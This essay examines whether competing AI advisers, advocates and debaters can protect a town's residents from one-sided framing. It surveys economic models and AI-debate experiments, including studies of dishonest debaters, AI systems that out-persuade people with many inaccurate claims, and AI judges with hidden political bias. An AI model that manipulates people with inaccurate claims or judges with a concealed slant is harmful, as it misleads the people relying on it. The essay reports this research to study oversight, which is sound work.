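Adding advisers is safe only if they can all reveal exactly the same facts, which is a stricter condition. Even then, Gentzkow and Kamenica's main result covers only the least informative equilibrium. If the advisers have the same access and exactly opposed interests, they reveal everything they can. But these results assume that the advisers speak simultaneously and that nobody can bury a fact under useless messages. When advisers take turns, each may stay quiet for fear that one disclosure will provoke further disclosures. This is a risk in any design with several rounds of replies.

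### Several biased AI systems and one user

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI. They ask whether a user who has no perfectly aligned AI adviser, meaning one that wants exactly what she wants, can consult several with different biases and do about as well as if she had one.

The user chooses an action *a*, such as housing or the park, without knowing the state of the world *y*, such as the condition of the ground. Her utility is *u*(*a*, *y*), and adviser *i*'s is *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*), both between 0 and 1. The advisers have information she lacks, and their utility depends on her action whether or not she credits them for it.

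Before any conversation, each adviser commits to a *conversation rule*, which determines how it will respond to anything the user might write. Collina and colleagues compare this to a company releasing an AI model with fixed weights. The user knows the rules, talks to each adviser privately, works out what the answers imply and chooses an action. The paper analyzes Nash equilibria, in which no adviser could do better by changing only its own rule.

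The central condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities comes close to the user's own:

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε* for every *a* and *y*.

The weights *w* are nonnegative and add up to 1. The constant *c* raises or lowers every option equally, and *ε* is the largest error allowed. The user's utility therefore has to be near the *convex hull* of the advisers' utilities, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The weights have to exist, but nobody has to know them. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system favors its sponsor's drug, but if every relevant company sponsors one, the favoritism averages out.

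A single resident might have one adviser that overvalues housing by *b* and another that undervalues it by *b*. With weights of one half, the biases cancel and the average of the advisers' utilities equals the resident's utility. The biases don't have to be the same size. If the first adviser overvalues housing by 2*b* instead, weights of one third and two thirds cancel them.

Some invented numbers show why this helps her. The park is worth 0.5 to her on any ground. Housing is worth 0.7 on firm ground and 0.4 on soft ground, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Without the survey she chooses housing, which is worth 0.55 on average. With it, she chooses housing on firm ground and the park on soft ground, for an average of 0.60. If *b* is 0.15, the survey affects everyone as follows:

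| | Average utility without the survey | Average utility with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| Adviser that overvalues housing by *b* | 0.70 | 0.675 | −0.025 |
| Adviser that undervalues housing by *b* | 0.40 | 0.525 | +0.125 |
| Adviser that overvalues housing by 2*b* | 0.85 | 0.75 | −0.10 |

The resident's gain of 0.05 is the average of the changes for the two advisers with opposite biases, −0.025 and +0.125. The proof uses the same arithmetic. If her gain is a weighted average of the advisers' gains, then whenever she gains, at least one adviser also gains and so has a reason to publish the survey.

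The protection disappears if her two advisers overvalue housing by *b* and 2*b*. Weights of *w* and 1 − *w* give an average tilt of *wb* + (1 − *w*)2*b*, or (2 − *w*)*b*, which is at least *b*. The constant can't remove this tilt because it changes the values of housing and the park by the same amount. Both advisers are worse off if she sees the survey, so there is an equilibrium in which neither reveals it and she chooses housing even when the ground is soft.

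She still has a weaker guarantee. The best available weighting puts all the weight on the less biased adviser. Setting *c* to −*b*/2 then splits the error evenly between housing and the park, so *ε* equals *b*/2. The theorems below limit her loss to 2*ε*, so she can lose at most *b*, or 0.15. In this example she loses 0.05.

### The three guarantees

Collina and colleagues prove three results, which differ in how the user behaves. All of them use the weighted-average condition.

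| What the user does | What else must be true | What she gets in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Consults every adviser and takes the best action | A single perfectly aligned adviser could lead her to the best action | Within 2*ε* of what that adviser would give her |
| Consults every adviser, reports her estimates honestly, and usually takes the best action | Her information and the advisers' are substitutes, so having one makes the other less useful | Within 2*ε* of the best possible, minus losses from inexact estimates and occasional poor choices |
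| Tests every adviser and then uses only the best | Nothing more | Within 2*ε* of what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her |

In the middle row, the user follows a *quantal response* rule, which makes better actions more likely without making the best one certain. Small differences in what she learns therefore cause only small differences in what she does. The proof needs this property because the advisers no longer lead her to exactly the right answer.

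The losses in that row can be large. With two possible actions and a 1 percent chance of failure, the published formulas require about 600 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee her estimates are accurate to within 0.1. This is a worst-case bound, and real conversations may need far fewer rounds, but the proof doesn't show this.

The last row is the most practical for a town, which could try out several mediators and then hire one. An adviser that isn't chosen still has a stake in the decision, so if the leading adviser serves the user badly enough, some rival would rather serve her well than leave the decision to the leader. But the user needs to know how well each adviser would serve her on average, and a town deciding about one plot has no series of similar decisions to test them on.

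All three guarantees require advisers that respond to one another. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who thinks a defendant has a two-thirds chance of being guilty. A prosecutor who assumes the judge will hear no one else reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. A defense lawyer who makes the same assumption reveals just enough to get every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones acquitted. The judge listens to both and is right two-thirds of the time, which is no better than convicting everyone. If each lawyer took the other into account, the judge would reach the right verdict every time. Companies that tune their AI advisers without considering rivals may therefore give users a choice of biases without leaving them better informed.

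The theorems also concern one user with one utility function, but the nine residents have three different sets of weights, and the condition would have to hold for each set. If one adviser cares only about homes and the other only about green space, neither adviser's utility depends on the pump house, so no weighted average of the two does either. The theorems then guarantee nothing to the two residents who care about heritage, though the park's adviser might still bring up the pump house to win their votes.

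### Do real models average out?

Collina and colleagues tested whether AI systems come close to satisfying the condition. In the first test, GPT-4.1 mini rated the actions in 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt describing an ordinary person with common sense. Those ratings stood in for the user's utility, and 100 rewordings of the prompt produced the advisers. The best weighted combination of advisers had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single adviser.

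For films, the target was real viewers' average rating. The reduction was about 75 percent, or 71 percent when the weights had to add up to 1. A simple average of the film advisers did worse than the best single adviser. The third test compared nine language models' answers to Pew opinion polls with those of individual Americans. A weighted combination of the models' answers again came closer to people's answers than any single model's did.

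These results support a weaker claim than the theorems require. They measure average squared error, whereas *ε* is the largest error for any action in any state, so a combination that does well on average can still be badly wrong about one decision. The advisers in the ethics test were rewordings of the prompt that defined the user, so it isn't surprising that their errors partly canceled. However, results were similar with more distinct characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst.

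They also used small tables of utilities and up to six advisers to simulate the version in which the user picks one adviser. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicted. In most cases, adding a second adviser brought a significant improvement.

More advisers help most when their errors are independent and center on what the user wants. Even then, with two actions and two states, the paper's formula requires 254 advisers to get every error in their simple average below 0.1 with 95 percent probability. If all the advisers lean the same way, no number is enough, so the benefit of adding advisers depends heavily on how similar commercial models are.

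### Is framing left out of these models?

The user starts with complete lists of actions and possible states, and a probability for each state, so she always knows which questions to ask even if she doesn't know the facts. The pump house would not have surprised her, because she would have known all along that there might be an old building on the plot and how much she would care about it. If nobody mentioned one, she would have drawn conclusions from the silence.

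The advisers can't change her agenda either. They could not persuade her to convert the pump house into flats unless that plan was on her list from the beginning. She would also treat "five residents support housing" and "four residents oppose it" as the same report.

The models do include the power to withhold facts, which is an important part of framing power. They give good reason to expect that advisers with opposed interests will expose a fact the residents know to ask about. They give much less reason to expect that competition will protect residents from an omission nobody thinks to question, or from a misleading interpretation of facts everyone already has.

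### Competing over what the facts mean

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies persuaders who can't hide or add facts and compete only over how to interpret them. In the main example, an investor considers an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. The correct interpretation is that all five had the same underlying chance of success. An investor who began with no idea what that chance was would put the next startup's chance at 57 percent.

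A persuader then claims that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. This raises the estimate to 80 percent. The investor accepts this false interpretation because the record is more probable under it (8.3 percent) than under the correct one (1.7 percent).

This way of choosing between interpretations limits persuasion, because an interpretation that makes the evidence unsurprising can't also make it a reason for a big change of mind. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the builder is reliable, and everyone knows the builder's record. To raise this to 50 percent, an advocate for housing has to multiply it by 2.5. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, any interpretation with that effect gives the record a probability of at most 1/2.5, or 40 percent. The park's advocate can reply that any builder would have had the same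 record in those years. That interpretation gives the record a probability of 100 percent, so the resident adopts it and goes back to 20 percent.

Competition therefore has nearly the opposite effect here to the one it has in models where advisers reveal facts. If one persuader wants to raise the listener's estimate, another wants to lower it, and the listener is open to any interpretation, the only equilibrium leaves the listener believing what they believed before seeing the evidence. The investor ends up at 50 percent, although the record justifies 57. Froeb and colleagues' perfect court, which also picks the most likely interpretation, avoids this because each side's interpretation must imply a figure for the damages.

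Honest persuaders are at a disadvantage in this contest. A persuader who faces only the correct interpretation can push the investor's estimate as high as 99 percent. An opponent who wants the investor to reach the accurate estimate of 57 percent can offer a false interpretation that supports that estimate and fits the record 29 times better than the correct one. The persuader can then push the estimate no higher than 76 percent. An AI mediator with a duty to describe the evidence accurately, including how much of it is probably chance, could easily lose to a rival whose story fits the evidence more closely.

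The model assumes rather helpless listeners, who never come up with their own interpretation or discount one because its source is biased. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report similar results when listeners hold biased persuaders to a stricter standard of fit. When listeners accept only some kinds of interpretation, competition weakens the effect of the evidence without eliminating it. Evidence with only one plausible reading keeps its full effect.

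The order of the speeches can also matter. In one extension, the jury begins the second speech with the belief it formed after the first, and a prosecutor who speaks first can sometimes secure a conviction that no later reinterpretation can prevent. But most people in Chong and Druckman's experiments gave more weight to the later frame, so this extension fits best where the first argument has become a settled opinion.

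Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find that persuaders do better when they can tailor a private message to each listener. In one example, a broker wants two investors to buy into the same fund. One thinks the fund has a 20 percent chance of being good, the other thinks 40 percent, and each needs at least 50 percent to invest. The broker can persuade both with separate messages but not with the same one, because a story that fits well enough to convince the optimist raises the pessimist's estimate to only 38 percent. An AI advocate that chats privately with each resident has the same advantage, which it would lose if a rule required it to publish every argument to all nine.

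The nine residents' opinions can be interpreted in more than one way. If five of them mention rents, the housing advocate can present this as proof of a lasting shortage. The park's advocate can reply that rents were in the news that week, so people would have mentioned them anyway. If both arguments succeed, the housing advocate's exaggeration does not mislead the residents, but they also learn nothing from what their neighbors wrote.

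Persuaders have this freedom because they choose an interpretation after seeing the evidence. Some experimental economists now register their hypotheses in advance to limit this freedom in their own work. Before commissioning a ground survey, a town could ask both advocates to state which results would count against their side. This would not work for the nine opinions if the advocates had already read them.

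## What have experiments on AI debate found?

Economic models of competing advisers assume a listener who follows a fixed rule. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have studied debates in which the listeners are real people or weaker AI systems. In an *AI debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question before a *judge*, which can be a person, a group or another AI system. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues unopposed for an assigned answer.

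These researchers want to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, so nearly all their questions have correct answers, which lets them measure whether a debate helped. A choice between frames usually has no correct answer, so only some of the findings carry over to it.

### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

Developers train AI systems partly on people's judgments of the systems' answers, which works badly when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training the systems through a game instead. Two copies of an AI system each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

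Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the point on which the argument ends, rather than compare everything about the two places.

In a mathematical example, Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below about a million, and the judge can check only one number at a time. Alice must also say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. She then divides that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks.

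Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. With perfect players and a judge who can do only quick checks, debate can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who sees one answer without an opposing debater can settle only questions in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. In the original version of debate, the honest debater might need an impossible amount of computing to defend the truth. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which a realistic amount is enough, even if the dishonest debater has far more.

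With human judges, the proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues thought experiments should test this, but ran only a small one without people. Two debating programs could see a handwritten digit, while a third program, the judge, saw only six of its pixels. The judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits from random pixels, and the honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time when it and a liar took turns choosing the pixels.

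In the proposed game, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. An advocate for the park cannot choose its position, and neither can the debaters in most later experiments, where the researchers assign one side the wrong answer.

### What happened when people judged

Results up to 2024 were mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer questions about a long story. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where judges could not read the story but could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as the AI debaters became more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training a model by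 having it debate itself also made judges more accurate. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues reported the same year that when judges could see all the evidence, debate was not consistently better than letting them answer alone. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had already found that a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and tangled that the honest one has no short reply.

Debate therefore seemed to help most when the debaters could point to evidence that the judge could not otherwise see. Residents who read a mediator's summary instead of all nine opinions are in the same position as that judge. Consultancy is also weak when the judge cannot see the evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people played the consultant, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

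Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, with 507 people, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, and made sure about half the participants began with a false general belief. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also give the wrong answer to a question about American policy toward them. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

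| What people did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate, then answered the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then decided by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted with weights for confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.028), so debate corrected more mistakes than it caused. But the debate group started about ten points below the consultancy group, and below the 50 percent expected from guessing. If the debate had only confused people into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen by more than half as much as it did. The final scores for debate and consultancy are about 9 points apart. Judging by the percentages, one group had roughly 90 people and the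 other 80, so chance could easily produce that gap.

The related question tested whether people had changed their general belief or only one answer. Someone who had read about American policy might have to say whether a supersonic plane that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight. The final score was 58.4 percent, almost the same as in the first row, so Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over. But that score was not significantly better than guessing.

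The voting results are more encouraging, though they come from regrouping people who had already taken part. Reading the debate separately and then voting seems to have been enough, since discussing it in groups afterwards did not improve accuracy (63.0 percent before and 62.2 percent after). Weighting votes by confidence makes sense if the residents are deciding a factual question, such as whether the ground under the plot is firm, but in the choice between housing and a park it would just give more weight to people who are sure of themselves.

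### Judges who already have a view

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people who already had opinions, as most people in a local dispute do. In 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions, 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, all with access to relevant sources.

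Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell slightly from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. People with mainstream views and skeptics both gained about 7 points from debate. The difference between the methods came mostly from people with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63.4 to 55.9 percent after consultancy. Skeptics improved under both methods, and debate's 4.7-point advantage among them was not statistically significant.

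When people began with the right answer and a single consultant argued for the wrong one, they ended with the right answer only 49.3 percent of the time. Debate made switching from right to wrong much rarer among people with mainstream views, who did so in 8.6 percent of debates, compared with 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions.

These figures support letting people hear a second side, but they exaggerate what a town would gain by replacing an ordinary mediator. A consultant in these experiments has to argue for a falsehood about half the time, which no town would ask of its mediator. The comparison fits better if the mediator has a slant that nobody knows about, because then the residents also hear only one side and don't know whether to trust it.

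### When the judge is a weaker AI model

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers have also tried AI judges that are weaker than the debaters. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to several of these, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though chance might explain that drop. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

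The researchers also told some AI judges to start from a false belief about the topic. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in this condition from 3.5 to 20.2 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. The instructions also let the judges change their minds if the debate gave them good reason to, so the results partly depend on how each model balances two conflicting instructions.

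In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions that predict when debate will help. One AI model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. A second model, the critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the first model argued alone. This is a fairer baseline than ordinary consultancy because no model had to defend an answer it considered wrong.

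The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models, with gains of 7 to 16 points on a score that combines success at recognizing right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule.

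They also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single independent critique provided nearly all the benefit with less computation. This is encouraging for the design with one mediator and an assigned challenger, which needs only one extra AI system and one round of objections. But the challenger has to be better than the residents at finding what is missing, and the residents have to check what it finds. They can walk over to the plot to see whether there is a pump house, but they have no similar way to check the claim that heritage deserves to come first.

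### Can a debate settle which frame to use?

A summary can open with either the shortage of homes or the pump house without lying. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to reward whichever debater said "the most useful true thing". In a dispute over frames, both sides may say only true things and disagree about which of them is useful, so neither side gains an advantage from lies being hard to defend.

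Debate can still correct the factual claims a frame relies on. If the park's advocate says any housing plan would destroy the pump house, the other side can produce the plan for flats. If the housing advocate says rents have doubled, the other side can check. This makes some frames much less persuasive. But the residents may agree on every fact and still weigh homes, green space and heritage differently.

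Even a perfect debate might give the residents a poor view of their options. The vacation debate was short because it followed one line of argument to the end and left out beaches, prices and the weather in August. A debate about the plot could spend all its rounds on whether the pump house can become flats and never mention where children will play. Irving and colleagues recognize that many judgments require combining several lines of evidence, and they propose that one debater summarize all the evidence while the other challenges any part of the summary. This brings back the problem of who writes the summary, although the other debater can now attack it.

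How a debater presents the evidence also matters when there is a right answer. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to identify the culprit in a detective story after reading an AI debate. In some versions, the researchers changed how one side presented its case but kept the evidence in the story the same. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward that side on average (95 percent interval, 2.9 to 14.2). Some of the altered cases were against the culprit and others against an innocent suspect, so the changes in presentation helped both correct and incorrect accusations.

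Among nine residents, a shift of that size is about three quarters of a vote, and one vote decides a 5 to 4 split. The average probably overstates the effect of ordinary differences in style, because Liu and colleagues kept only the altered debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI model. On the other hand, style could sway residents more than it swayed the study's readers, who had a story full of clues and a cash bonus for finding the culprit. Residents choosing between frames have less to guide them.

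A few experiments have used questions without a right answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used moral dilemmas and contested opinions, such as whether advanced AI is a threat to humanity. The researchers asked four AI models for their views on each question several times, in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another before an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

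All four won more often when they argued for the position they had favored beforehand. The same tendency in AI advocates would put one faction at a hidden disadvantage. If the model behind both advocates favors parks, the housing side gets the less persuasive advocate, even though the town bought both sides the same product.

The judge's own leanings could also explain this result. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question about 85 percent of the time, regardless of which models debated or in what order. If it shared the debaters' opinions, they would win more often with positions they favored even if they argued no better for them. GPT-5's ratings of individual arguments support this explanation. Without knowing which model had written each argument or what that model believed, GPT-5 rated those that went against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant. An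 experiment with human judges could separate the two explanations, but this one had no human judges.

In the 2025 experiment, the second speaker also had an advantage when the debaters took turns, much like the advantage of the last word in court experiments. This advantage largely disappears if both sides write at the same time, without seeing each other's latest statement. For the residents, this would mean publishing both briefs together, then both replies together.

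Irving and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't require a correct answer. The organizer asks the judge's opinion after each statement, and if it is still swinging back and forth at the end, the debate has not worked. In the earlier example, where the housing advocate came up with the flats after the park advocate brought up the pump house, the town would have seen the majority reverse with each speech and known that the result depended on when it stopped the argument.

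### When one side has the stronger advocate

Debate requires opponents of roughly equal strength. Irving and colleagues warn that a debater who is too strong may be able to tell lies the other cannot refute. Their solution is to have a model debate a copy of itself, but when factions bring their own advocates, those advocates may not be equally strong.

In the 2025 debates on subjective questions, OpenAI's o3 won more than 70 percent of its debates against the other three models, all on the market at the same time. Each pair argued both sides of every question, so o3 did not win by getting the easier positions. If one faction uses a model like that and another uses a weaker one, the residents may think the first faction has the better case only because its model is better at debating.

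The gap is also large when the weaker side has a human advocate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI systems and people try to change strangers' minds about British policies in online chats. On a 0-to-100 scale, the AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours researching them. Most of the debaters returned after practicing against the AI system that had beaten them, and they were still 4.1 points behind.

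The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. The people being persuaded could hardly tell which claims were inaccurate.

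These chats resemble consultancy more than debate because nobody argued the other side. An AI system should benefit less from inaccurate claims if an opponent can check them as fast as it makes them. A volunteer from the residents' association could not keep up, because the AI conversations averaged 37 claims each, which would take an evening to verify.

The town can apply this finding by limiting the length of each brief and the number of claims in it, for both AI and human advocates. The experiment limited length and speed together, so it does not show which mattered more. But when advocates exchange written briefs, writing quickly gives no direct advantage, and length is easy to control.

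Labels that disclose an intent to persuade also help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that they make a chatbot less persuasive, even on issues where AI had previously moved opinion by 10 to 21 points. But both advocates would carry the same label, so the stronger one would probably still be more persuasive.

How much an unequal contest matters depends on who is open to persuasion. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested how 336 people responded to chatbots that argued from political values. The transcripts suggest that moderates who were willing to listen changed their minds more than people with extreme views. In the vote on the plot, the three firm housing supporters would probably ignore a brilliant advocate for the park, but the two who also care about old buildings might listen, and their votes decide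 the result.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A faction with a better advocate therefore gains most if the vote comes right after the debate. Delaying the vote by a few weeks might help, but the study did not measure how much of the effect remains by then.

Giving every faction the same model removes the most obvious inequality but transfers some power to the company that makes it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that suppliers could influence such contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A model that refuses to argue for demolishing a historic building, or argues for it weakly, would put the housing side at a disadvantage that no one in the town chose. Before choosing a model, the organizers could have it write the best brief it can for each side and ask people from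 both factions to read the results.

### When an AI system picks the winner

An organizer might use an AI judge to save the residents time, for example by having it choose which of several briefs they read. The judge's political leanings would then affect the outcome before any person sees the arguments. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) measured such leanings in four open models from the Qwen and Llama families.

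The researchers first used 5,376 debates between people on the website Debate.org. When a model read both sides of a debate, it preferred the left-leaning participant in 61 percent of the relevant comparisons and the right-leaning participant in 33 percent. It agreed with human voters on the winner only 57 percent of the time. The models also favored people who seemed knowledgeable, which would disadvantage a resident who mentions the pump house briefly and clumsily.

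To test whether the models favored left-leaning speakers only because those speakers defended positions the models already held, the researchers generated new debates in which speakers of every political orientation defended both sides of 62 propositions. For example, a left-leaning and a right-leaning speaker might both oppose a tax increase, the first because it burdens workers and the second because it expands state power. The models were still more receptive to the left-leaning speakers, by 13.6 percentage points after statistical adjustment. When the position was conservative, the models had accepted 37 percent of the left-leaning speakers' arguments by the last turn, compared with 11 percent of those from radical-right speakers.

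The two opponents of the tax increase want the same decision and differ only in which consideration they put first, so a preference for one over the other is a preference between frames. An AI judge with that preference could choose the left-leaning brief against a housing plan over the right-leaning one, and residents would see only the left-leaning reasons. The town would then have given the judge much of the framing power it had hoped to divide between the advocates.

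The direction of the bias can change with the training data. Elbouanani and colleagues further trained copies of one Qwen model on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia. The copy trained on Wikipedia favored left-leaning over right-leaning speakers by 13.1 points, while the copy trained on Grokipedia favored right-leaning speakers by 1.2 points. A town that finds its AI judge balanced would therefore have to test it again after every update.

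The study did not include the leading commercial models, and other AI models did most of the labeling, although people checked samples. In most of the conversations, the model was also a participant that somebody was trying to convince. A judge instructed to be impartial might do better, but Claude 3.5 Haiku had such instructions in the 2025 debates and still chose the same side most of the time.

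Using several AI judges does not always help. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, a judge who alone held the correct view gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong view corrected it 17.7 percent of the time. Panels that mixed different models and personas showed the opposite pattern, most clearly with seven judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes how a forceful speaker in a discussion among AI evaluators can persuade the others to accept a poorly supported verdict. Having different models vote separately avoids some of this pressure, but it does not remove a bias that all the models share.

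A town could test its AI judge with the method Elbouanani and colleagues used to find the bias. The organizers would write the case for keeping the pump house twice with the same facts, once as a matter of shared local memory and once as a matter of respect for tradition and property. If the judge consistently ranks one version above the other, it should not decide which briefs the residents read.

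## Do rival AIs end up offering the same frame?

A second AI system is a check on the first only if it behaves differently. Two rival mediators may be so alike that both leave out the pump house. An advocate for housing may end up arguing for the park. Two advocates that argue well may still benefit from not challenging each other too hard. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

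### How alike are different models' answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. An *embedding* model then turned each answer into a long list of numbers that works like a direction in space, so that texts with similar content point in similar directions. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

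Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o produced some identical phrases. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore add little diversity.

These figures are cosine similarities, so quoting them as "71 to 82 percent", as people often do, wrongly suggests that the models share about four fifths of their ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked what score would count as high. The only reference point in the original study was the similarity between answers to different questions, which is about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question score higher than that, because they share a topic and a vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the 0.11 figure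 as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level the original study treated as convergence. The original study's same-question pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the likeness it found was real.

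Neither study had a usable set of human answers. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) found one in an existing collection, with about three human answers to each of 390 prompts in 13 languages. They compared these with answers from 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All three studies used the same embedding model, so their results are on the same scale, although the questions differed.

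| Two answers compared | Typical similarity | Study |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers to different questions | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Different people, same question | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| AI answers with different ideas, same question | 0.70 to 0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Different models, same question | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Different models, same question | 0.71 to 0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
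| One model asked repeatedly, same question | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

By Davey and colleagues' figures, one model asked repeatedly gives less varied answers than a group of people, and using different models closes about half the gap. A rival mediator built on another model should therefore add variety, though less than another person would. The comparison between models and people is not very precise, because the models' answers were about four times as long and the researchers checked the effect of length only for repeated answers from one model. They also tested no commercial models. In Basque, the people's answers were more alike than the models'.

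None of these scores measures frames. If one summary of the nine opinions opened with rents and another with the pump house, the two would share most of their words and could easily score above 0.8, but they could still lead to different votes.

Schaeffer and colleagues also used a method that is more useful for this purpose, which was to record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in about 80 percent of 750 answers from 15 recent models, and sculptors, pickpockets, weavers and trains made up much of the rest. A town could similarly run each candidate mediator several times on a set of opinions and note which consideration comes first in each summary. If 80 percent of the summaries open with rents, two summaries picked at random will both do so 64 percent of the time.

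### Do models miss the same things?

Likeness does most harm when the first mediator has overlooked something. Suppose each of two mediators has a 50 percent chance of missing the half sentence about the pump house. If their oversights are independent, both miss it 25 percent of the time. If the chance of an oversight is *p* and the correlation between the two mediators is *r*, both miss it with probability

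*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

With a correlation of 0.8, that is 45 percent, so the second mediator barely reduces the risk.

Real models' mistakes seem to be correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies. A town that uses the two best models may therefore get two that make similar mistakes.

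Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a similar pattern in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all old models by now, estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters.

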